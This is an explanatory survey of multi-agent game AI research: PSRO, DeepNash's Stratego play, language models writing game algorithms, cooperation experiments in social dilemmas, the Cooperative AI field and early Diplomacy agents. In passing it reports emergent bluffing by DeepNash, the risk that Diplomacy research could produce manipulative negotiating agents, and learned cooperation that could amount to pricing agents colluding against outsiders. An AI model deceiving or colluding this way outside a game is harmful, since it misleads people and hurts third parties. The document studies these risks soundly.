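If each new policy had to beat only the latest one, the process would go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock forever. Responding to the equilibrium of the whole table prevents this cycle. Rock-paper-scissors is the worst case, because the table must include every strategy in the game before the process stops. The method is useful when a few good policies are enough.

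Step 3 is ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The opponents' policies stay fixed during this step, so the learner can treat them as part of its environment. Lanctot and colleagues had found that agents learning side by side become too used to one another and play badly with others, so they gave every policy on the list at least a small probability. Each new policy therefore also trained against opponents outside the equilibrium.

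The table is expensive when there are many players. With ten policies for each of six players, it has to cover a million combinations.

### DeepNash

Stratego is too large for any of these methods. Each player starts by arranging 40 pieces whose ranks are hidden from the opponent. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) count about 10⁶⁶ possible arrangements, compared with about a thousand possible pairs of private cards in poker. A search like ReBeL's would have to keep a probability for every arrangement. CFR tables had reached about 10¹⁴ information sets, over a hundred orders of magnitude fewer than Stratego would need. PSRO might need an enormous list of policies.

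Their program, DeepNash, does no search and learns from scratch by self-play. The obstacle is that self-play can cycle without converging. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) showed in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* that this happens in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information for a common family of learning rules. Players using these rules gradually favour whatever has worked best so far, and their strategies keep returning close to where they started.

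Matching pennies is a small example. Alice and Bob each show heads or tails, and Alice wins if the coins match. If she shows heads too often, Bob shifts towards tails. She then follows him to tails, he shifts back to heads, and the cycle repeats. The equilibrium, half heads and half tails, is at the centre of this cycle, and the average over many rounds comes close to it. CFR uses this average. But when the strategies are large neural networks, researchers must either store every version or train another network to imitate their average, which introduces errors. DeepNash needs the final strategy to be good without averaging.

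Perolat and colleagues therefore change the payoffs. If r is Alice's original payoff when she plays action a and Bob plays b, her new payoff is

r − η log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + η log(μ(b)/μ_ref(b)).

Here π and μ are Alice's and Bob's current strategies, and π_ref and μ_ref are fixed reference strategies. Alice loses reward when she plays an action more often than her reference does, and she gains the reward that Bob loses for departing from his reference in the same way. The game remains zero-sum, and η sets the size of the penalty. The penalty acts like friction, so the players' strategies spiral in to a single resting point instead of circling.

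That resting point solves only the altered game, so DeepNash makes it the new reference and trains again. With each repetition, the strategies get closer to their references, so the ratios in the formula approach 1 and their logarithms approach 0. Gemp and colleagues describe the 2020 version as gradually reducing the extra term. DeepNash instead keeps η fixed, and the term shrinks because the reference moves closer to the strategy.

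Perolat and colleagues start matching pennies with both players' reference strategies at 99.9% heads and η at 0.2. The players first settle with Alice showing heads 90% of the time and Bob 26%. Using those strategies as the new references gives 47% and 39%, and repeating the step gives 48% and 50%. A larger η makes each stage settle faster but keeps the players closer to the old references, so more stages may be needed.

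In April 2022 DeepNash played 50 ranked matches against strong human players on Gravon, an online games site, and won 42. This put it third among ranked players for that year and for all time. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight other Stratego programs. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, co-wrote the paper and helped find weaknesses in earlier versions of DeepNash.

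These results show that DeepNash is strong, but they don't show how close it is to equilibrium. Measuring its exploitability would require computing a perfect reply to its strategy, which is impossible in a game of this size. A patient opponent might still find a weakness that didn't appear in the 50 matches.

DeepNash also bluffs. In one game it chased an opponent's 8 with a scout, one of the weakest pieces, as if the scout were the powerful 10. The opponent sent a spy, which can capture a 10, and lost it to the scout. No one had programmed DeepNash to bluff or rewarded it for bluffing. A player who never bluffs gives away information with every move, so a good strategy for a game like this includes some deception. Perolat and colleagues say they use words like "bluff" because a human observer naturally would.

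### More than two players

Games that have more than two players or aren't zero-sum may have many equilibria with very different results. Gemp and colleagues summarise several methods that DeepMind's team developed for selecting a single solution.

Alpha-Rank models players who keep switching to strategies with higher payoffs and calculates how much time they spend in each combination of strategies over the long run, rather than looking for a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, players use each strategy a third of the time. In the dinner game, where Alice prefers Italian food and Bob prefers Thai, the two outcomes in which they eat together rank equally, above the others. The answer is unique and takes relatively little compute to find. The team also used Alpha-Rank to rank game-playing agents, since a chess-style rating can't represent three agents that each beat one of the others.

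Other members worked with correlated equilibria, in which players receive joint recommendations and none gains by disobeying alone. The maximum-Gini rule picks the one that spreads probability most evenly over the possible outcomes, by maximising one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. Standard software can solve this problem. The team used the resulting equilibrium in PSRO in place of the Nash equilibrium in step 2.

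However, a unique equilibrium is not necessarily good. In the game of two drivers at a crossing, the maximum-Gini rule lets exactly one driver go 64% of the time, stops both 30% of the time, and lets both go 6% of the time. Each driver's average payoff is zero, compared with one half under an ordinary traffic light.

ADIDAS, another of the team's methods, looks for a Nash equilibrium in games with many players. It begins with so much random noise in the players' choices that each player chooses almost uniformly among their actions, which makes the equilibrium easy to find. It then reduces the noise in steps, starting each step from the previous solution. This path leads to one particular equilibrium, even if the game has others. The team tested it on the game with seven players, 21 actions each and over 12 billion payoff entries.

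These methods determine which equilibrium to compute. They help a player only if the others have chosen the same one, and a person or a rival company's agent might not have.

### Language models as authors

In 2026 four researchers at Google DeepMind published two papers in which language models take over part of this work. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and a scoring function selects which versions to keep. They gave it the code of an existing CFR algorithm to modify, with the goal of reducing exploitability. It scored each version on four small games, including forms of poker and Liar's Dice.

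Li and colleagues then compared the best version with seven algorithms designed by people, on those four games and 14 others. It had the lowest exploitability on 15 of the 18. One change was to shrink negative regrets very quickly, so that an action that did badly early on soon gets another chance. Another was to leave the first 500 of 1,000 rounds out of the average. When Li and colleagues removed this delay, exploitability on new games typically rose a hundredfold.

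Other parts of the program mostly helped on the four games used to develop it. The volatility tracking that gives the algorithm its name made a sevenfold difference on those games and almost none on others. Li and colleagues then wrote a simpler version with only the three most important changes, which was typically about a quarter less exploitable on new games. They found a similar pattern when AlphaEvolve rewrote the equilibrium step of PSRO. They conclude that the model is most useful for proposing ideas that researchers then test and simplify. The results come from a single run of AlphaEvolve and games with fewer than 350,000 information states, and the new algorithms have no proof of convergence.

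*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) changed step 3 of PSRO by having a language model write a program to beat the current mix of opponents, instead of training a neural network to do so. The model received the rules of the game and either the opponents' code or a description of it. In some versions it could also revise its program based on how well the program did.

They tested the method in 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs from old competitions. A uniformly random player breaks even, and a good player wins by spotting patterns. One version of the method won 160 points a match on average and lost 38 to its worst opponent. A version that used AlphaEvolve lost 25 to its worst opponent but won 50 on average. Ordinary PSRO with neural networks lost 109 on average. A language model that chose each move directly did slightly better overall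 than the best version, but it had to run 1,000 times per match.

In a small poker game with a six-card deck, the AlphaEvolve version lost 4.4 chips over 100 hands to a near-equilibrium strategy, while PSRO with neural networks lost 58.4. True exploitability could be higher, because these losses were measured against a few fixed opponents rather than a perfect one.

Hennes and colleagues argue that the main advantage is that people can read the strategies. Neural network policies, they write, are hard to interpret, trust or debug, which is a barrier to using them where mistakes are costly. Their best poker program estimates how likely the opponent is to fold and how likely its own hand is to win. It then calculates the value of a raise as

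chance of a fold × pot + chance of a call × average result of playing on for the larger pot.

Against an opponent who always folds, the program bluffs constantly, because a raise wins the pot whatever the cards are. Against an opponent who always calls, it raises only with strong hands. A reader can see the reasons for this behavior, whereas researchers could only watch DeepNash's bluffs and guess why it made them.

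A readable strategy helps anyone who has to check an agent before using it, and this is the part of the work closest to safety. The evidence for this benefit is thin, though, because Hennes and colleagues read and explained their best programs but didn't test whether other people could predict what a program would do or find a flaw in it. Their best rock-paper-scissors program combines 32 predictors and weights each one's vote by the fifth power of its score. Someone could follow every line and still have to run the program to find out its next move. The model also writes the comments that explain the code, and those could be wrong. Hennes and colleagues say it is an open question whether the method can handle games as large as Stratego, where a readable strategy would be most valuable.

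## Cooperation between learning agents, from 2017

Poker and Stratego reward players only for beating each other. In mixed-motive games, players can often do better by cooperating, and an equilibrium is a poorer guide to how they should play. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind began training agents in such games to see when the agents would cooperate. Three of the researchers, Vinicius Zambaldi, Marc Lanctot and Thore Graepel, also worked on PSRO that year.

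### From a payoff table to a grid world

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player cooperates or defects in a single move. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, argued that real dilemmas rarely come down to one move. A fishing crew that overfishes does so over a whole season, to varying degrees, while watching what other crews do. Cooperation is then a property of a policy, not of a single action, and an agent has to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to.

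Their definition starts from a game with many steps, in which each player sees only part of the world. The researchers label some policies as cooperative and others as defecting, play them against each other, and record the long-run payoffs. As before, R is the payoff for joint cooperation, P for joint defection, T for defecting alone and S for cooperating alone. The game is a sequential social dilemma if

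- R > P and R > S,
- 2R > T + S, so that cooperating together beats taking turns to exploit each other, and
- either T > R, which they call greed, or P > S, which they call fear.

The prisoner's dilemma has both greed and fear. The game of Chicken has only greed, because joint defection is the worst result for both players. A stag hunt has only fear, because a player wants to cooperate but might be the only one who does.

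Leibo and his co-authors built two games on a grid. In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, which grow back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam. Two hits remove the other agent for a while, but firing itself earns no points. The researchers varied how fast apples grew back and how long a removed agent stayed out. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples were scarce and when removals lasted longer. Agents had nothing to gain by firing when apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them.

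The researchers built payoff tables by treating the peaceful agents from rich environments as cooperators and the aggressive agents from poor ones as defectors, matching them in pairs, and averaging the results. Most tables that met the definition of a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas. Two defectors did better than a lone cooperator because they kept removing each other, which gave each of them some time alone with the apples.

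In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either touches it, every wolf within a certain distance scores, and a joint capture is worth more than a solitary one. Larger bonuses and capture distances produced more joint captures. Some wolves found each other first and hunted together, while others found the prey and waited. The payoff tables for this game included prisoner's dilemmas, Chicken and stag hunts.

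When the researchers gave the agents larger neural networks, the agents defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Picking apples is easier than aiming a beam at a moving rival, so the extra capacity helped agents defect in Gathering. Hunting alone is easier than hunting together, so it helped them cooperate in Wolfpack. A payoff table can't show this difference, since both games can produce a prisoner's dilemma. The results also mean that greater capability could make an agent either more or less cooperative.

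In both grid games, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, cooperation is easier to sustain when players care more about future rounds. Patient agents in Gathering likely defected more because the benefit of firing at a rival comes only later.

In DeepMind's public account, *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) suggested that such models might help people understand and control the economy, traffic and the environment. They were more careful in the paper, where they said they modelled only cooperation that arises from habit. Their agents had small networks and did not reason about each other's learning.

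### Writing a social preference into the reward

If selfish agents end up defecting, one remedy is to change their rewards. Psychologists use the term Social Value Orientation for how a person weighs their own results against other people's. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

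An agent that earns 3 while the others average 1 has an angle of about 18°. If it earns 1 and the others average 3, the angle is about 72°, and equal rewards give 45°. Each agent has a fixed target angle θ*, and training maximises

U = r − w × |θ* − θ|,

where r is the agent's own reward from the game and w sets how much the preference matters. A target of 0° makes an agent selfish, 45° makes it favour equal shares, and 90° makes it an altruist.

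McKee and colleagues tested this in two games for five players. In HarvestPatch, apples grow in patches, and an apple grows back only if another is still hanging nearby. Taking the last apple in a patch destroys the patch for everybody. In Cleanup, apples stop growing when a nearby river gets too dirty, and an agent has to leave the orchard to clean it. Agents can also punish each other, which takes 50 points from the victim and 1 from the punisher.

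They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play. In some populations every agent had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average.

| Population | HarvestPatch: total reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
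| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

*Results after training. Equality is 1 when all agents earn the same and 0 when one agent earns everything.*

Selfish agents exhausted the apples in HarvestPatch and failed to keep the river clean in Cleanup. The uniform altruists earned much more in total, but very unequally. An agent's angle reaches 90° only if it earns nothing while the others earn something, which can't be true of every agent at once. Most of the altruists worked for the group while a few collected the apples. The mixed populations averaging 75° avoided this, and in Cleanup they earned over three times as much in total as the uniform altruists.

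Within two of these mixed populations, agents with higher targets behaved more considerately. They were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch and stayed farther from other agents to avoid stripping the same patch. In Cleanup, they removed more pollution and went to the river while apples were still in view.

McKee and colleagues credit diversity for these results. In HarvestPatch the median agent's reward averaged 27.8 across mixed populations and 15.8 across uniform ones, and in Cleanup it averaged 14.4 and 4.2. But they didn't train a uniform population at 75°, so the best mixed populations differ from the uniform ones in their average target as well as their variety. They tested both kinds of population only at an average of 45°. At that average, mixing raised the total reward in HarvestPatch from 666 to 764, a small gain compared with the variation between runs, and both kinds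 of population earned almost nothing in Cleanup. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets helped slightly in HarvestPatch when the average was high, and had no clear effect in Cleanup. The evidence that generous agents help a group is therefore stronger than the evidence that variety does.

The remedy also depends on developers keeping the preference in their agents. McKee and colleagues quote an old observation from social psychology that when one person acts for another's benefit, the other often does better by acting in their own interest. A company whose generous agent meets its rivals' selfish ones would lose out and have a reason to switch the preference off.

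A second remedy is the peer-to-peer contract, which lets agents bind themselves without changing their preferences. Suppose the players in the earlier prisoner's dilemma can sign a contract that commits both to cooperate and takes effect only if both sign. Each gets 4 if they both sign; otherwise they play as before and each gets 2. Signing can't hurt either player. But something has to enforce the contract, and two agents may use a contract to gain at the expense of a third.

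### The case for cooperative AI

In December 2020, researchers who had worked on these experiments helped write *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which set out a programme for a wider field. Seven of its eight authors were affiliated with DeepMind, and the eighth, Allan Dafoe, led the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford. They argued that AI research had mostly tried to make individual agents more intelligent and should now also improve the ability of groups to solve problems together. They defined cooperative AI as research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare, and wanted to keep it distinct from looser ideas such as beneficial or trustworthy AI.

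The paper divides the necessary abilities into four parts, and illustrates them with self-driving cars:

- **Understanding** means knowing what others want, believe and can do. A car should be able to tell whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it.
- **Communication** means exchanging information that others can use and trust. A car might warn those behind it about debris, or recognise a police officer's wave.
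- **Commitment** means making a promise credible. A driver may let another car into the lane only if it will move on across and not stay there.
- **Institutions** are the rules and norms that shape everybody's incentives, such as a charge for driving at busy times.

Commitment addresses the prisoner's dilemma most directly, because each player would promise to cooperate if the other's promise were binding. The section on institutions draws on mechanism design, including the kind of auction that search engines studied. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that people might state what an institution should achieve and let a learning system design it. They warn that such a system might outperform a simple voting rule but lose people's trust because nobody could follow how it worked.

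"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" describes three downsides of cooperation. First, it can hurt outsiders. Criminals cooperate through anonymous markets, bidders collude in auctions, and pricing software may learn to keep prices high without an explicit agreement between the firms using it. Preston McAfee had raised the pricing problem two years earlier. Second, many cooperative skills also serve coercion. An agent that understands others can find their weaknesses, and an agent that can make credible promises can make credible threats. Third, cooperation often depends on coercion, as when a court punishes a breach of contract, so researchers may not be able to teach one without the other.

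Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless propose that large and widely shared gains in cooperative ability tend to make people better off. They argue that cooperation by definition helps those who take part, while gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both improve. They add that, historically, larger cooperative structures have tended to outlast smaller rivals.

The argument depends heavily on the gains being widely shared. If one company's agents become much better negotiators than everyone else's, their skill at coercion isn't offset by everyone else's. Dafoe and colleagues concede that cancelling also works less well for destructive threats than for threats that only transfer money, though they think deterrence often restrains destructive threats too. They leave open when the harm to outsiders outweighs the benefit, and ask whether some abilities favour cooperation.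 The ability to make contracts may be one, since all sides have to agree to a contract, whereas one side can make a threat alone. The ability to send messages that a listener is free to ignore may be another.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation

The paper accompanied *Cooperative AI*, a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Graepel, Amodei and colleagues (2020), including Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and the game theorist Vincent Conitzer, organised the workshop. Dafoe, Bachrach and colleagues (2021) followed it with a commentary in *Nature*, also called *Cooperative AI*, which announced a new charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation, on 4 May 2021. The foundation says it was founded with a $15 million commitment from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures. GovAI, Dafoe's Oxford centre, credits the paper with bringing about the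 foundation on its page *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*.

An early version of the Cooperative AI Foundation's website lists Dafoe, Horvitz, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Dario Amodei (who now runs Anthropic) and Ruairi Donnelly as prospective trustees. The current page no longer lists Amodei or Donnelly, and adds Thore Graepel of Google DeepMind, Jesse Clifton of Macroscopic Ventures and Audrey Tang of Taiwan. Dafoe has since joined DeepMind. The advisers include Joel Leibo and Edward Hughes of DeepMind, and Noam Brown, who built Pluribus and is now at OpenAI. The foundation is independent of the companies, though many of its trustees and advisers work for them.

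The Cooperative AI Foundation's first major grant, of $500,000, went to Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University to develop game theory for advanced AI agents. The Swiss funder gave the laboratory another $3 million, according to the foundation's *Announcements*. The foundation says it wants "differential progress", meaning faster progress on abilities that raise welfare in many settings than on abilities that are equally useful for deception or threats. It has funded Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University to measure coercive abilities, which would help it make this distinction. It admits that researchers haven't yet fully defined cooperative intelligence.

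### Tests with unfamiliar partners

Agents that learn together adapt to one another, so a high score among training partners is poor evidence of how they will treat unfamiliar agents. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) points out that in mixed-motive games, an agent that can't adapt to a newcomer may miss a chance to cooperate.

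DeepMind released Melting Pot in 2021 to test for this. It separates a game into a substrate (the world and its rules) and a background population of other agents. Researchers train their agents on the substrate, then test them with background agents that were not part of training. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of grid games, still uses sequential social dilemmas.

Concordia applies the same approach to language models. Agents describe in ordinary English what they want to do, and a language model acting as game master decides what happens next. In 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google DeepMind sponsored a contest using it. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted final agents.

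All the agents ran on the same language model, Google's Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters. Teams wrote only the code around it, such as how an agent stored memories or weighed its options, so nobody could win by paying for a stronger model. The organisers built five settings:

- contestants on a reality show talk, then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma;
- friends who prefer different pubs try to end up in the same one;
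- merchants haggle over the price of fruit;
- workers decide whether to strike for higher wages;
- two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.

Each setting had two modes. In resident mode, copies of the submitted agent made up most of the group and background agents made up the rest. This tested whether cooperation survived when less cooperative agents joined. In visitor mode, a single submitted agent joined a group of background agents and had to work out their customs. The organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding gains it could share with others, which let them use its score as a measure of cooperation. They tested the final agents on 14 scenarios that the teams had never seen.

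The average score was 0.43, on a scale from the worst possible result to the best. Only five agents clearly beat the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". Agents scored ten to twenty percentage points lower when a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was the main skill that separated the best agents from the baseline.

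The five best submissions and the baseline then played one another. The agent that had ranked first came last, and the one that had ranked fourth won. This fits the organisers' view that cooperative skill depends on the partners, although Smith and colleagues note that their main rating method is unstable when agents are closely matched.

Many participants' agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios. Smith and colleagues suggest that the teams may have fitted their agents too closely to the practice scenarios, so the low scores don't necessarily show the limits of language models. Smith and colleagues tested only Gemma 2, which sometimes gave irrelevant answers. A much stronger model might do far better, or might be better at exploiting its partners.

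The scores also depend on whose gains the organisers count. In the strike setting, cooperation means that the workers stick together against the boss. This has the same structure as shops agreeing to raise prices, though most people would see the two differently. In both cases, a group does better by refusing to compete, and someone outside it loses. A high score shows that an agent can cooperate with its group, but not whether it would refuse to join a cartel.

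### Learning to cooperate from varied opponents

In 2026 Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team reported that agents may be able to cooperate without the preference for cooperation that Social Value Orientation gives them or the code that Concordia contestants wrote to encourage it. According to VentureBeat, the team used reinforcement learning to train language model agents against a mix of opponents, some of which were also learning while others followed fixed rules. Each agent saw only its own observations and tried to maximise its own reward.

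The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma without knowing which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to infer it from earlier moves and adjust during the match. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model changes its behavior in response to the text it is given while its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. The agents settled into stable cooperation, and they did better when they were told nothing about their opponents than when they were given a description.

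In the new setup, each agent adapts quickly to its opponent within a match, while training slowly changes its weights across many matches. Earlier methods assigned these roles to different agents, with a slow learner that took account of how a fast one would respond. A plausible explanation for the cooperation is that agents benefit from influencing opponents that adapt quickly. If an opponent learns within a few rounds that defection brings retaliation, the other agent gains by retaliating and then returning to cooperation. It would gain nothing by trying to teach an opponent that always plays the same way.

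The team used a new training method called Predictive Policy Improvement, but Alexander Meulemans, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that developers could get the same effect with standard algorithms. He recommended training agents with partners that differ in their instructions, weights or strategies, so that the agents could cope with new partners. McKee and colleagues were also interested in mixed populations, but here the variety is in the opponents' strategies and the reward includes no social preference.

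The claims about business use go well beyond the evidence in VentureBeat's account. The test was a two-move game that probably appeared in the models' training text, and VentureBeat gives no figures for how often the agents cooperated or how they performed in more complex games. Its example of the problem is two pricing programs that keep undercutting each other. If the programs belong to rival shops, learning to cooperate in this way would mean fixing prices without being told to.

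## Diplomacy and the building of Cicero, 2019–2022

After poker, Facebook's game researchers turned to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe. Only one player can win, but players need allies to do well, and they make and break alliances by talking. In 2022 the group, by then part of Meta, entered a program called Cicero in an online league, where it negotiated with people in English. Earlier programs had played without messages, and much of Cicero's design addresses their problems.

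### The rules that matter

The map has 75 provinces, and 34 of them contain supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and one unit for each. Gaining centres allows a player to build more units, and a player who controls 18 wins. Experienced players often band together to stop anyone from reaching 18, and then agree to a draw. Under the rule that Meta's researchers mostly used to score draws, a player's score is their number of centres squared, divided by the sum of everybody's squares. If three survivors hold 16, 10 and 8 centres, they score 61%, 24% and 15%. The seven players' scores add up to 100%, so the average is 14.3%.

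All units are equally strong, and only one can occupy a province. On each turn a unit may hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, help carry an army across water, or support another unit. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, explain support with an example. France orders its unit in Paris to move to Burgundy, and Germany orders its unit in Munich to do the same. The two are equally strong, so neither moves. If France's unit in Marseilles supports the move from Paris, France has two units against one and takes Burgundy. But if Italy attacks Marseilles, that unit can no longer give support, and the units from Paris and Munich block each other again.

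A unit can also support another player's units, and much of the negotiation is about this support. Before each turn, players talk privately in pairs, and nothing they promise is binding. Everybody then writes down their orders in secret and reveals them together. The game has no dice, so the only uncertainty is what the other players will do. A player who has arranged a joint attack learns whether the ally kept the agreement only when it is too late to change the orders.

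Researchers began with no-press Diplomacy, a popular variant in which players send no messages and can communicate only through their moves. Even this variant is difficult. A unit has 26 valid orders on average and a player may control up to 17 units, so a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions on a single turn, compared with fewer than 100 in chess.

### Playing without messages

Until 2019 the best Diplomacy programs followed hand-written rules. That year Philip Paquette and colleagues trained a neural network, DipNet, to imitate the moves in about 150,000 human games, and it easily beat the older programs. They then tried to improve it with reinforcement learning. The new version did better among other agents trained by self-play and worse among agents that imitated people.

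DeepMind's team looked for a form of reinforcement learning that would work. Anthony and his co-authors started from a network that imitated people and improved it in a loop:

1. Sample some candidate actions for one player, and several combinations of moves that the other six might make.
2. Estimate the value of the position that each candidate leads to, average over the other players' moves, and choose the best candidate.
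3. Play many games this way, train the networks to predict the chosen actions and the final results, and return to step 1.

Step 2 finds an approximate best response to the other players. In the variant that did best, each new policy responded to a randomly chosen earlier policy, to avoid the cycles that PSRO also guards against. One copy of this agent scored 19.4% against six DipNets, while one DipNet scored 0.8% against six copies of the agent. The agent was still easy to exploit, and the strongest opponents the team built to beat its agents won 48% of the time.

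Anthony and colleagues also discussed the risks of moving to the full game. Players use messages to mislead as well as to make deals, so research on Diplomacy might help somebody build manipulative agents. The researchers proposed using the game as a contained setting for studying how manipulation arises and how to detect it.

Facebook's first agent, SearchBot, combined imitation with the regret matching that had worked in poker. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, trained a network on 46,148 games from the website webDiplomacy, and it learned its moves only from players with above-average ratings. On each turn, SearchBot used the network to list the most likely actions for each player, usually about five per unit. It estimated the value of a combination of actions by assuming that everyone would follow the network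 for the next two or three rounds of movement. Regret matching then found an approximate equilibrium of the game limited to the listed actions. The theory did not guarantee that this would work with seven players, but SearchBot averaged a score of 26.6% over 116 anonymous games against people and ranked 17th of 901 players on the site.

SearchBot used human games to list likely actions and to predict what would happen next. In 2021 Bakhtin and colleagues removed both uses. Their agent, DORA, started from random networks and learned entirely by self-play. Without human games, good actions were hard to find. In one position they describe, Austria can save itself only by playing one of two exact combinations of orders, and a random choice would find one about once in a million tries. DORA took actions that already looked good, changed the orders of a few neighbouring units, and added the best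 new combination to its list if it beat the current equilibrium. This applies the idea behind PSRO to a single turn.

### Superhuman against one, poor among seven

DORA first played a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, which is zero-sum. Its opponents were top human specialists, who could practise against it without limit beforehand. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the much harder side. Its overall score was 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. It was clearly better than the best human players, but it wasn't close to equilibrium, since a program trained specifically to exploit it won about 86% of games even against its strongest version.

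The seven-player version of DORA is the agent mentioned earlier that played well only by its own conventions. The table gives the score of one agent against six copies of another, where 14.3% would mean they were equally good. A third agent in the table learned by self-play but started from networks trained on human games.

| One copy of | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs | Against six human-started agents |
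|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | 3.2% and 7.5% | 2.2% |
| Human-started agent | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

The two figures for DORA against DORA come from two training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Each version did badly among copies of the other, so DORA had trouble with unfamiliar agents as well as with people. A plausible reason is that supporting an ally only works if the support matches the ally's move exactly. Two allies who could attack in the north or in the south gain nothing if each is used to a different plan. Self-play does not favour the conventions people use, and more computing power would not change that. Similarly, agents that invent a way of talking through self-play have no reason to arrive at English.

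The agent that started from human play did much better, but only while the researchers limited how far it could drift from that play. They got their best results when they used the human-trained network to propose candidate actions during self-play and stopped training early. Meta's next method built this limit into the agent's objective.

### Planning near an anchor

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, started from a trade-off. A network that imitates people predicts their moves well but plays weakly. A program that searches for an equilibrium plays well but predicts people badly. Their method, piKL, gives each player a payoff that combines the two aims:

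Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the player's ordinary expected payoff, πᵢ is her strategy and π₋ᵢ stands for everybody else's. The anchor policy τᵢ is a network trained to imitate people. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far her strategy strays from the anchor:

D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ) = Σ πᵢ(a) log(πᵢ(a)/τᵢ(a)),

where the sum runs over all actions a. It is zero when the two are identical, and it grows when she often plays an action that people rarely choose. The number λ sets the price of straying.

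Suppose λ is 0.1 and Alice has two actions, worth 1.0 and 0.8. People in her position choose the better one only 10% of the time. If she always plays the better action, the divergence is log(1/0.1), or 2.3, so the penalty is 0.23 and she gets 0.77 after it. If she copies people, there is no penalty and she gets 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. She does best by playing the better action 45% of the time, which is worth 0.89 before the penalty and 0.85 after it.

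The best mix has a simple formula. If Alice has chosen well, she can't gain by moving a little probability from one action to the other. This means that Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) must be the same for both actions, where Q(a) is the expected payoff of action a. Rearranging gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

She multiplies each action's anchor probability by exp(Q/λ), then scales the results so they add up to 1. With λ at 0.1, the better action gets 0.1 × e¹⁰, about 2,203, and the other gets 0.9 × e⁸, about 2,683. The better action's share is 2,203 out of 4,886, or 45%.

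| λ | Probability of the better action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 0.03 | 0.99 |

*Two actions worth 1.0 and 0.8, which the anchor plays with probability 0.1 and 0.9.*

Alice nearly copies the anchor when λ is large and nearly always takes the better action when λ is small. Even with a small λ, she avoids an action that people almost never play unless it is clearly better.

So far the values are fixed, but in a game they depend on what the other players do, and the others are making the same calculation. PiKL therefore repeats it. In round t, it works out every player's Q values against its current prediction of the others, applies the formula to get a new strategy for each player, and mixes this into the running average:

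πᵗ = ((t − 1)/t) × πᵗ⁻¹ + (1/t) × (new strategy)

The average becomes the prediction for the next round. Meta later used this form in Cicero. The original version samples the other players' actions in each round and adds to λ a small term that shrinks towards zero as the rounds go by.

The example of the two allies who must both attack in the north or both in the south shows what the anchor contributes. Suppose they get 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, people choose the north 30% of the time, and λ is 0.5. Starting from the anchor, the calculation puts each ally's chance of choosing the north at 16% after one round, 13% after two and 12% after three, and it eventually settles at about 7%. Without the penalty, both attacking in the north would be an equally good equilibrium, and self-play might well have ended there. With the penalty, at this value of λ, it isn't an equilibrium, because a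 player who was certain that her ally would go north would still go south about a quarter of the time, and her ally would respond to that.

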